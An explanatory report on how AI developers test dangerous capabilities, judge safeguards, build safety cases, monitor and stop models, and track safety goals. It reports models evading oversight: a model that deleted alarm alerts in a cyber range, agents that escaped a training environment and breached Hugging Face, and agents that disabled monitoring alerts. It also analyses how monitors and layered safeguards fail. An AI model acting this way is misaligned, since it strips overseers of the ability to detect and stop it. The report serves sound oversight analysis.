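Twenty straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. At that rate, a hacker who made 12 attempts with the model would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Bringing the upper limit below 1% would take 299 straight failures, and each attempt might use hours of expensive computing.

The numbers in real tests are similar. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex 16 tries at each of 15 cyber range scenarios, and the model failed every try at three of them. By the same arithmetic, its true success rate on each of those three could be as high as 17%. OpenAI has warned that its usual method of calculating confidence intervals, which repeatedly resamples the model's attempts, gives ranges that are too narrow near 0%. If every attempt fails, the method gives a range from 0% to 0%, as if the task were impossible for the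 model.

This is also the easy part of the problem, because the calculation assumes that the attempts resemble those an attacker would make. More attempts with the same poor scaffolding would narrow the range without making the conclusion more reliable.

### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Because it is hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, developers now apply the stronger safeguards unless the evidence shows that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 version of this rule required them unless the company had determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

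The case for this rule is that leaving out safeguards a model needs could do more harm than applying safeguards it doesn't need. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *H* the expected harm of leaving such a model without the safeguards, and *L* the loss from applying them to a model that does not need them. The safeguards are worth applying if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. If the harm is 99 times the loss, a probability of just over 1% is enough. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attached a probability to the decisions described below, so outsiders don't know how likely it must be that a model is over the threshold before the developers apply the safeguards. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would cover almost any model, since nobody can be completely certain that a model is below the threshold.

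Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it had improved on some of the proxy tasks, and Anthropic decided then to give its next most advanced model stronger protections whether or not it had established a need for them. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a sister model, improved less and did not approach the threshold, so the rule distinguished between the two models.

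Anthropic observed that determining whether a model has reached a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. It released Opus 4 with the protections in place while it was still studying whether the model needed them, and said it might remove them if the model did not. Without the rule allowing this, Anthropic would have had to choose between delaying the release and releasing the model without protections it might need.

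Two months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models had already been on the verge of High, and several improvements that each look minor can together cross the threshold. A developer that compared each model only with the one before might miss this, because no single step would look big enough to worry about.

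OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a High rating in cybersecurity in February 2026 because it was the company's first model to pass the indicative thresholds on all three hacking tests. It matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on capture-the-flag challenges and scored slightly higher on CVE-Bench, 90% to 87%. The gain was larger on the cyber range, where it solved 12 of 15 scenarios against 8. In one of the hard scenarios, after setting off too many alarms, it found a key left in a log, got into the alarm system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI then fixed this oversight in the test, but a real attacker would also use an exposed key. The model solved none of the scenarios in a separate set of planning-heavy attacks run by the security company Irregular. OpenAI chose High on this mixed evidence, and it used the same "cannot rule out" wording about Astra that August, before it reached a firmer finding.

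### Does the formula hide what is known?

One objection to such ratings is that a developer could say it "cannot rule out" a capability whether the chance that the model is over the threshold is 5% or 95%. OpenAI's own statements have blurred this difference. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could fully automate cyberattacks, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the model was the company's first that "hits 'high'". A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a forum post about Opus 4, was also unsure how a model reaching a level differed from it being treated as if it had.

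A provisional rating can also remain in place for a long time. In August 2025, OpenAI repeated its precautionary wording about biology for GPT-5. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published almost a year later, OpenAI was still "treating" its new models as High in biology and cybersecurity. Once safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to pay for a study that would determine whether they are necessary, and the public may never learn whether the original concern was right.

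Defenders of the practice reply that waiting for proof would defeat its purpose. In *Risky Business*, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held up the ChatGPT agent rating as an example for other developers because OpenAI had acted without definitive evidence. NTI seems right about the decision, but the objection still applies to how companies report it. They could answer most of it by publishing their own estimate of the probability that a model is over the threshold, alongside the scores. OpenAI already publishes many of the scores, so readers can see that the evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex was mixed.

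### A trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial is the closest thing to a direct test of the biology threshold. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its known genetic sequence, and included growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no protocols, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones.

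All participants could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. In that analysis, AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures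 even when they did not finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial like this would have missed the effect almost two times in three. On the other hand, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the tasks into a single project, which the participants did not have to do.

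Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result with models of the same generation. Their novices worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the hardest. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The two studies measured success differently, so the ratios are not strictly comparable, but much of the gap is probably because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Most of the biology tests that developers run on every model are question-answering tests.

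Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often did better than novices using them. People were not getting all the help the models could give, and they may get better at using them. Likewise, participants in the laboratory trial who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The models available from the trial's first day included Claude Opus 4, to which Anthropic had applied the stronger protections as a precaution a month earlier. The modest average effect suggests that the model was not far over the threshold, if it was over at all. But the range extends to 2.6 times the success rate, which does not rule out meaningful help, so under the rule the protections would stay. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

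The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. A trial of this kind can show whether an old precaution was necessary, but its results come too late to help developers decide whether the next model needs one.

### Tests that run out

Cheaper tests go out of date in another way. When models get too good at them, the tests can no longer distinguish a model that is safe to release from one that is not. In July 2025, no OpenAI model could complete a cyber range scenario about an online shop, even with hints. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that November, passed a scenario of the same name. On a set of virology questions, even the older GPT-4o already scored above the human average in the July tests.

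METR's time horizon ran into this problem in 2026. The method needs tasks long enough for the model to fail at regularly. When there are few of them, the horizon falls near or beyond the longest tasks in the set, and the estimate depends heavily on the curve fitted to the results. This is why the range around METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. The lower end is enough to show that the model can do substantial work on its own, but a developer trying to rule out a danger needs to know the upper end, where the estimate is nearly useless. METR's longer tasks of November 2026 make it possible to measure longer horizons, but the same problem will return once models can do most of those tasks too.

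Developers can add harder tests, as OpenAI has done repeatedly for cybersecurity. This keeps the tests informative but makes trends harder to follow. When OpenAI replaced its set of hacking challenges in 2025, models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower on the new set, and OpenAI had to retest older models to make a fair comparison.

### Measuring AI research from the inside

Thresholds for automated AI research depend most heavily on the developer's own measurements. In February 2026, OpenAI used two tests to rule out a High rating in self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex. In one, the model had to reproduce changes that staff had made to the company's private code. In the other, it had to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. In July, OpenAI again placed its newest models below High.

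These problems are realistic, probably more so than those in any public test. But outsiders cannot rerun them without OpenAI's code and records, and 20 problems is a small sample. The test also doesn't directly measure the effect that the threshold describes, which is a considerable speedup of a research team. A model might diagnose few of the hardest failures and still produce that speedup by doing the team's routine work.

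Anthropic's marker, a doubling of its research pace, is closer to what matters but harder to measure, because someone has to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI. A doubling was near the middle of METR's range for October 2026, so METR could not rule it out. If Anthropic treated this threshold as it treated the weapons threshold in 2025, the stronger security and monitoring it plans for a doubling would already be due.

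## How developers judge whether their safeguards are sufficient

Once a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards, it has to work out whether the ones it has built are good enough. Capability tests are little help with this because they measure how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, but not how likely the safeguards are to fail.

At OpenAI, staff set out the evidence on whether safeguards are sufficient in the Safeguards Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI wants the report to identify the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm and match each one with the safeguards meant to prevent it. Staff must also describe how well those safeguards work, assess the residual risk, and note any important limitations in the information.

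Matching safeguards to routes to harm shows which routes have no safeguard. A company with excellent refusals and a quick way of banning malicious users would have an impressive list of safeguards, even if nothing stopped an employee from copying the weights. The method's weakness is that staff can list only the routes they have thought of.

OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and what score counts as good enough, as it does for its capability tests. There is no general pass mark, so the advisory group still has to judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. If the group isn't confident that they do, it can ask for more tests, or recommend better safeguards or a more limited deployment.

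OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing, because they can reuse those from earlier deployments. Reuse is reasonable for a system that bans malicious accounts, which works much the same way whichever model a customer uses. It is riskier for safeguards that depend on the model, such as refusals, because a new model may be easier to trick than the last one.

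### Misuse by people and harm by the model itself

OpenAI distinguishes between malicious users who get a model to help with an attack and misaligned models that cause harm without being asked. Some safeguards address both risks, but a developer needs different evidence for each.

A developer can rely on refusals to stop malicious users, on monitoring to catch those who get past the refusals, or on giving access only to trustworthy people. Much of this can be tested, at least in principle. The developer can pay experts to attack the refusals and record how many succeed and how long they take. It can also add known examples of misuse to ordinary traffic and count how many the monitors catch. The hired attackers are fewer than the real ones and have less time, but they are trying to do the same thing with the same product.

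No human tester can stand in for a misaligned model, so the developer has to test the model itself, which may behave well because it has recognised the test. OpenAI lists several claims that a developer might make: the model cannot carry out the harm on its own, it consistently applies human values or follows instructions that rule the harm out, human and AI overseers can catch and stop it, or it lacks the access it would need. The first claim is probably the easiest to test, but it is also likely to be the first to stop being true, because companies are trying hard to build models that can work alone for long periods. After that, the developer has to rely on alignment, which is harder to measure, or on oversight and restricted access, which a capable model might try to defeat.

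The failure rate a developer can tolerate may also differ between misuse and misalignment. Suppose a model behaves well in all but one of every 10,000 tasks. A tester who watched it do 1,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If staff gave it 100,000 tasks a day, it would misbehave about ten times a day. Ten dangerous answers a day to malicious users might be tolerable if each user also needed a laboratory and months of work to do any damage. But a misaligned model that already has access to the company's code may need nothing else to do damage.

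Test results for a monitor also depend on the model it was watching. A monitor that caught nearly all of one model's bad behaviour might catch much less of the next model's. For example, OpenAI says a model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat as it reasons. The company therefore evaluates how easy each model is to monitor, during training and before deployment.

### Safety cases and what would defeat them

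A safety case turns this evidence into an argument that others can challenge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the overall claim, including a definition of "safe enough". The arguments explain why the system meets the objective, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

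Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a 2024 model. The goal is to show that the model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because its capabilities fall below certain limits. The evidence includes test results, expert advice on where to set the limits, and reports from outsiders who attacked the model. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in scaffolding and prompting, and for a limited amount of further training. If the model exceeds either allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

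No existing test could establish a probability as low as one in 10 million. Even 20 straight failures at a task are consistent with a success rate of 14%, as the earlier calculation showed. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim it would be sound. But such a number is still useful, because anyone who tries to derive it from the evidence will soon find the weakest step.

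A safety case also requires a developer to explain why following its own framework makes the model safe enough. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer that met all its commitments while its staff used an unmonitored hacking model, could have documented full compliance and still had no safety case for that model.

A good case that safeguards are sufficient makes clear what would defeat it. For example, a company might argue that its model's refusals stop novices from getting help with a pathogen because 40 experts attacked the refusals for two months and found no reliable way through. Someone could defeat this argument by finding a way through, or by showing that the experts never tried a technique that has since become common, or that the company has since retrained the model. Either of the last two would remove the company's reason for believing that the model is safe, which should be enough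 to reopen the decision even though it wouldn't show that the model is dangerous.

In an early real example, OpenAI arranged in November 2026 for a team from Apollo Research to work inside the company for four months and assess four claims. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion (covertly working against their developers' intentions), that strong testing does not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. One clear attempt would disprove the claim about internal use. That claim also depends on the claim about detectable reasoning, because the absence of recorded attempts is much weaker evidence if the reasoning behind an attempt is not detectable.

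Other industries adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for this and that critics think they can give a false sense of assurance.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning runs and provided guidelines on what a safety case should include. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star", so the guidelines describe a goal and do not show that its training runs already meet it. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the internal or external deployment of the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

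The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. For example, developers should check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and track how often models recognise that they are in a test.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case, writes a dissent, and independently assesses the risk. The team responsible for the training has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. A run should pause automatically if a priority alert goes unanswered for too long. Auditors should have enough access to check the case, and the company should have a plan to immediately pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, invalidates the safety case.

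That last provision may be the most valuable because it makes permission to train depend on the safety case remaining sound. Without it, a training run could continue even if its safety case went out of date a week after approval.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that full implementation would be a very large improvement on current practice but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worried about the guidelines' habit of enumerating risks, which shares the weakness of the Safeguards Report. He also wanted the company to treat any attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard blocked the attempt or the model gave up. This seems right. If containment stops a model from breaking out, the developer has learned something good about its containment and something bad about its model.

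Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. This requirement goes beyond an aspiration, but approval shows only that someone accepted the safety case's argument, which could still be bad.

Engineers in older industries use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that work on AI safety cases could produce the same result. Their main complaint is that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from safety-critical industries without much of the method. In those industries, engineers develop a safety case from the start of a system's development until its decommissioning, whereas AI researchers have concentrated on the decision to deploy a finished model.

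Feakins and colleagues compare safety cases for AI with aerospace practice. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the argument for its safety. A developer that tests a finished AI model and finds nothing wrong has little evidence of safety beyond those tests. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover earlier choices too, such as whether to change the training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. They also object to separate safety cases for each stage of development, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

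Researchers often justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. But if AI developers don't use those industries' methods, they can't cite those industries' record as a reason to trust their own safety cases.

Some of Feakins and colleagues' criticism of research proposals also applies to OpenAI's guidelines. Although the guidelines start before deployment and cover how developers construct training tasks, they produce a case only for the stage between pretraining and deployment.

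The comparison with aerospace is limited because nobody can yet explain a model's good behaviour the way engineers can explain why a turbine blade holds. Evidence gathered throughout development would therefore prove less about a model than about an engine, but it would still be worth having.

### How quickly OpenAI can notice and stop a model

Since August 2026, OpenAI has published several figures on how it monitors and stops its models. Some are targets or estimates, and others come from actual events.

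| Figure | What it measures | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Time from the monitoring system picking up concerning activity to an alert | Target |
| About 20% | Computing power spent on monitoring, as a share of what the monitored models use to produce their output | OpenAI's estimate; it varies by type of work |
| 35 seconds | Longest time from a stop instruction to the end of the model's output | Maximum stated by OpenAI |
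| About 30 minutes | Time from the agents' escape to an alert, in a replay of the July incident | Result of OpenAI's simulation |
| Within 15 minutes | Time to flag a model that reached the internet in September | Result from one real incident |

The 20% estimate comes from OpenAI's August post on pacing development. It means a company needs roughly enough extra computing power to run a sixth job for every five it monitors. A company short of chips would therefore have a strong reason to monitor less.

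The 35 seconds apply to Control Room, a central system that OpenAI announced on 9 November. Each research job needs authorisation from Control Room to get output from a model, and OpenAI can withdraw that authorisation. If Control Room becomes unavailable, all requests fail. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI as measuring the time from when Control Room receives the instruction to stop. The figure therefore excludes the time that monitors take to detect the problem and that people take to decide what to do.

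Under OpenAI's target, an alert may take 30 minutes, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. With the 35 seconds added, a model could keep acting for just over an hour after the monitors first picked up its behaviour, without anyone missing a target. OpenAI wants to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but this would shorten the total by only about 1%, and faster detection and decisions would help far more.

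CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the underlying process may keep running after a stop, although it gets no more output from the model. A program the model had already started could presumably continue for a while. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for the system, or said how often the system has stopped jobs or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

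OpenAI replayed the July agents' recorded activity through its new monitors, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to step in before the models reached outside services, as The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active during the July tests, so the original failure was a gap in coverage.

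The replay is good evidence that the new monitors can recognise what the July agents did. It is much weaker evidence that they would catch the next incident, because OpenAI expanded the system after studying this one. The result is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged everything would have passed too.

The September detection deserves more weight because it happened during a real training run. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived. But it is a single case, and OpenAI may not know about any that the monitors missed, so 15 minutes may not be typical. All the figures also depend on the monitors working. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding tasks had weakened a monitoring system and turned off alerts (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts*, 2026).

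No one outside OpenAI appears to have published a check of any figure in the table. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR is due to assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, with reports to follow. Some researchers doubt that the outside assessors will see enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow.

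### Protecting the weights

A developer can monitor or stop a model only while it runs on computers the developer controls. Someone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can't ban the thief's account or recall the copy, so the other safeguards depend heavily on the security of the weights.

In 2024, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the strongest attacker that the developer could probably stop. The first level covers amateurs, the second covers professionals making opportunistic attempts, and the third covers criminal gangs and insiders. The fourth covers standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations, and the fifth covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

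A company can test the lower security levels by hiring people to break in. It has no comparable way to test the highest level, because nobody it can hire has the resources of a major intelligence service, and it might never discover a successful theft by one. The company would therefore have to support any claim to have reached that level mostly with argument.

RAND judged that a company could not reach the fifth level without help from government. A state that wants a set of weights can spend years on the attempt, recruit or threaten employees, tamper with equipment before delivery, and exploit software flaws that no one else knows about. A company has no intelligence service to warn it of such plans, and it has limited means of investigating its own staff. It also needs to keep the weights on many machines to serve its customers, which makes them harder to isolate. If a model is dangerous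 enough to require the fifth level, its developer can't become ready just by spending more.

### How much protection layers add

Since no single safeguard is fully reliable, developers combine several, an approach OpenAI calls "defense in depth". This helps less if the safeguards fail for the same reasons.

Imagine a developer with three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of harmful attempts. An attempt succeeds only if it gets past all three. If the safeguards fail independently, the share that succeeds is

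0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that one attempt in twenty exploits a weakness that all three safeguards share, and so defeats all of them at once. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attempts overall, which means that it misses about 5.3% of the remaining attempts, and here the failures are independent. The share that succeeds is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

This is 50 times as many, yet a developer that tested each safeguard separately would see the same 10% in both cases. It has to attack the whole system at once to tell the two cases apart. Sixty attempts like those in the example would have about a 95% chance of including at least one success if the shared weakness exists, compared with about 6% if the safeguards are independent.

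Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 5%. A fourth that missed 10% of attempts for unrelated reasons would cut it to about 0.5%. A developer should therefore choose a mediocre safeguard that works differently from the others over a better one that works the same way.

Safeguards can share ordinary weaknesses, such as running on the same server or sending alerts to the same overworked engineer. In July, OpenAI's models first reached the internet through an unknown flaw in an internal service. OpenAI has since removed some potentially vulnerable shared services and redesigned its network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet.

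The 5% figure also assumes that attackers find the shared weakness by chance. Once someone knows about it, they can use it every time, and almost every attempt will succeed.

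## Whether safeguards will be finished before the capabilities arrive

A developer may know which safeguards its next models will need and still not finish them in time. Its margin is the date a capability arrives minus the date the safeguards for it are ready:

margin = capability date − safeguard date

If a capability arrives in June and its safeguards aren't ready until September, the developer has to spend three months either holding the model back or running it without the protection it needs. Nobody knows either date in advance, so a developer can at most estimate the chance that the safeguards will be late.

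### How much a delay matters

Suppose a security project takes 12 months, and the company's best model can do 12-hour tasks when the project starts. If the length of task that models can do doubles every seven months, it will be 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times as long when the project ends, or about 39 hours, which is roughly one working week. If it doubles every four months, it will be 2^(12/4) = 8 times as long, or 96 hours, which is more than two working weeks. The company has to decide at the start which of these models to design its security for.

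If a dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next 24 months, safeguards due in month 12 have a 12/24 = 50% chance of being late. If they slip by four and a half months, which is how far Anthropic moved one of its security goals in 2026, the chance rises to 16.5/24 ≈ 69%.

Those percentages understate the harm from the slip, because it also lengthens the gap. Under the original plan, there is a 50% chance of a gap, which would last six months on average, so the expected time without protection is three months. After the slip, the chance rises to 69% and the average length to just over eight months, so the expected time without protection is 5.7 months, nearly twice as long.

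Project finishing dates are usually uncertain too. In this simple example, only the average finishing date affects the chance of being late. If the work could finish at any time between month 12 and month 18, that chance is 62.5%, the same as if it were sure to finish in month 15. A company that uses its target date in the calculation will be too optimistic if its projects usually overrun.

Anthropic provides one public example of how long safeguards take to build. In October 2024, it described the protections it was building for its third safety level, including classifiers that check questions and answers in real time. It first applied that level seven months later, in May 2025, and the work had started before October.

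Even in hindsight, it can be hard to say when a safeguard became ready. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap involving its classifiers that it had previously missed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It then retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A developer that had calculated its margin from the day it switched on the classifiers would have miscalculated it.

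### Early rules for when to test again

The first safety frameworks were designed to leave a margin without predicting dates. They required new tests after a set amount of progress, as Google DeepMind did with its early-warning tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy also required tests every three months and included a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning that a model should pass its tests by enough that the company could scale up sixfold before reaching the threshold.

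A buffer like this buys less time when progress speeds up. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, which makes a ninefold increase in effective scale. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts

12 × ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 9.8 months.

If progress goes twice as fast, the yearly increase is 81-fold and the buffer lasts 4.9 months. That is shorter than the seven months between Anthropic publishing its plan for its classifiers and first using them.

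Anthropic reviewed its compliance with these rules in October 2024. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it said the extra time had improved elicitation. It extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushing. In one risk area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it conceded that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence.

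The longer interval probably led to better tests, but it also left more time for unexpected gains between them. If the length of task a model can do doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7 times in three months and 2.8 times in six. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Anthropic later dropped the checkpoints based on effective computing power altogether.

### Anthropic's dated goals

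Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap gives more information about when its safeguards might be ready. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the roadmap's entries as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", rather than hard commitments. Anthropic hopes that publishing them will push several departments to finish difficult work that competes with commercial priorities. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot achieve it.

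The table lists the roadmap's dated goals from February to late November 2026, with outcomes as Anthropic reports them in its change log and its *Previous goals* archive. The current dates for the three February goals still open match those thezvi copied when the roadmap first appeared.

| Goal | Original date | Latest date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three exploratory "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Unchanged | Met, in a log entry of 2 April |
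| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Unchanged | Met on 29 March; Anthropic set no further goal |
| Moonshot: first phase of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", without a focus on physical security |
| Moonshot: prototype for tracing outputs to a particular set of weights | 30 September 2026 | Unchanged | Met |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Unchanged | Met, by a framework dated June |
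| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Unchanged | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
| Find ways round its own safeguards better than outside hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Unchanged | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Unchanged | Open |
| Move towards "eyes on everything" in internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | Unchanged | Open |
| "Leveling up across the board" in security | 1 July 2027 | Unchanged | Open; Anthropic added two areas on 19 October |
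| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Unchanged | Open; new on 19 October |
| Propose ways for governments to target the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Unchanged | Open; new on 19 October |

### What counts as done

By its own account, Anthropic has met six of these twelve goals, retired one and still has five open. It has moved only one date. This record is weaker than it looks, because three of the six goals it met required only that it begin some projects, write a report and publish policy proposals, which a company could do without making its weights any harder to steal.

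The data-retention goal is a good example. Many of Anthropic's customers have "zero data retention", an arrangement that keeps sensitive information private but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic promised to write a report on the problem and, within six weeks, either to set a new goal or to announce that it would not. It finished the report three days early and announced on 5 May that it would not set a new goal, so it kept its promise but the public still has no date for the safeguard. Anthropic said it was already working on a major project to improve retention for certain future models, and that other internal processes would keep the work moving.

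The policy goal was also easy to meet, because Anthropic only had to publish a proposal, whether or not any government adopted it. Its June framework proposed rules for companies that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (Anthropic, 2026). The goal on the pace of development, due in January 2027, is even easier, because Anthropic can meet it by explaining why it decided not to publish a proposal.

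The result on finding weaknesses deserves much more credit. Anthropic runs bug bounties that reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer questions its safeguards should block. In February it set out, with only moderate confidence of success, to build an internal method that would match or outdo all the participants combined. By October, its automated system had attacked three generations of classifiers using the same eight questions as the bounty hunters. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

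Anthropic had chosen the comparison in advance, and the system could have failed it. The result still calls for some caution, because Anthropic judged it itself and has not yet published the fuller account it promised. The original goal covered classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological weapons. Also, finding more weaknesses doesn't make a model safer until someone fixes them.

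Anthropic's claims about its moonshot projects are more mixed. For the secure research environment, it built prototypes and measured how much they would slow its staff down, but it did not focus on the physical security controls in the plan. The archive nonetheless lists the project as completed. The project on tracing outputs went beyond a prototype, and Anthropic now signs all model output that passes between its internal systems. This would help reveal tampering with a model and has already caught one harmless fault.

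The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic kept the document public and regularly checked its models against it. It also planned to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, for instance by seeing whether its methods could catch models deliberately trained to be misaligned, but did only some of this. Anthropic stopped routinely checking a sample of training data for conflicts with the constitution because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

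That may be a sensible reason to stop a check, although a check that does not work would likely also find nothing. The larger concern is that Anthropic retired the goal without replacing it. Alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a dated goal. Anthropic says it is still considering which goals would be most useful there.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published with the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out a general weakness of the roadmap, which is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. They still came to think the roadmap valuable, because concrete near-term goals make it easier to judge whether the company's plans are realistic. They suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for the goals. Outsiders could then compare what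 the company spent with what it said it had achieved, which would help them check claims that are otherwise easy to make.

Anthropic's own employees are better placed to catch a misleading claim because all full-time staff can read the unredacted roadmap. The board can read it too, as can the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Many people who know the work could therefore recognize a false claim that a goal had been completed. This access helps less when the goal is vague, because staff could honestly disagree about whether it had been met.

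### When moving a date makes sense

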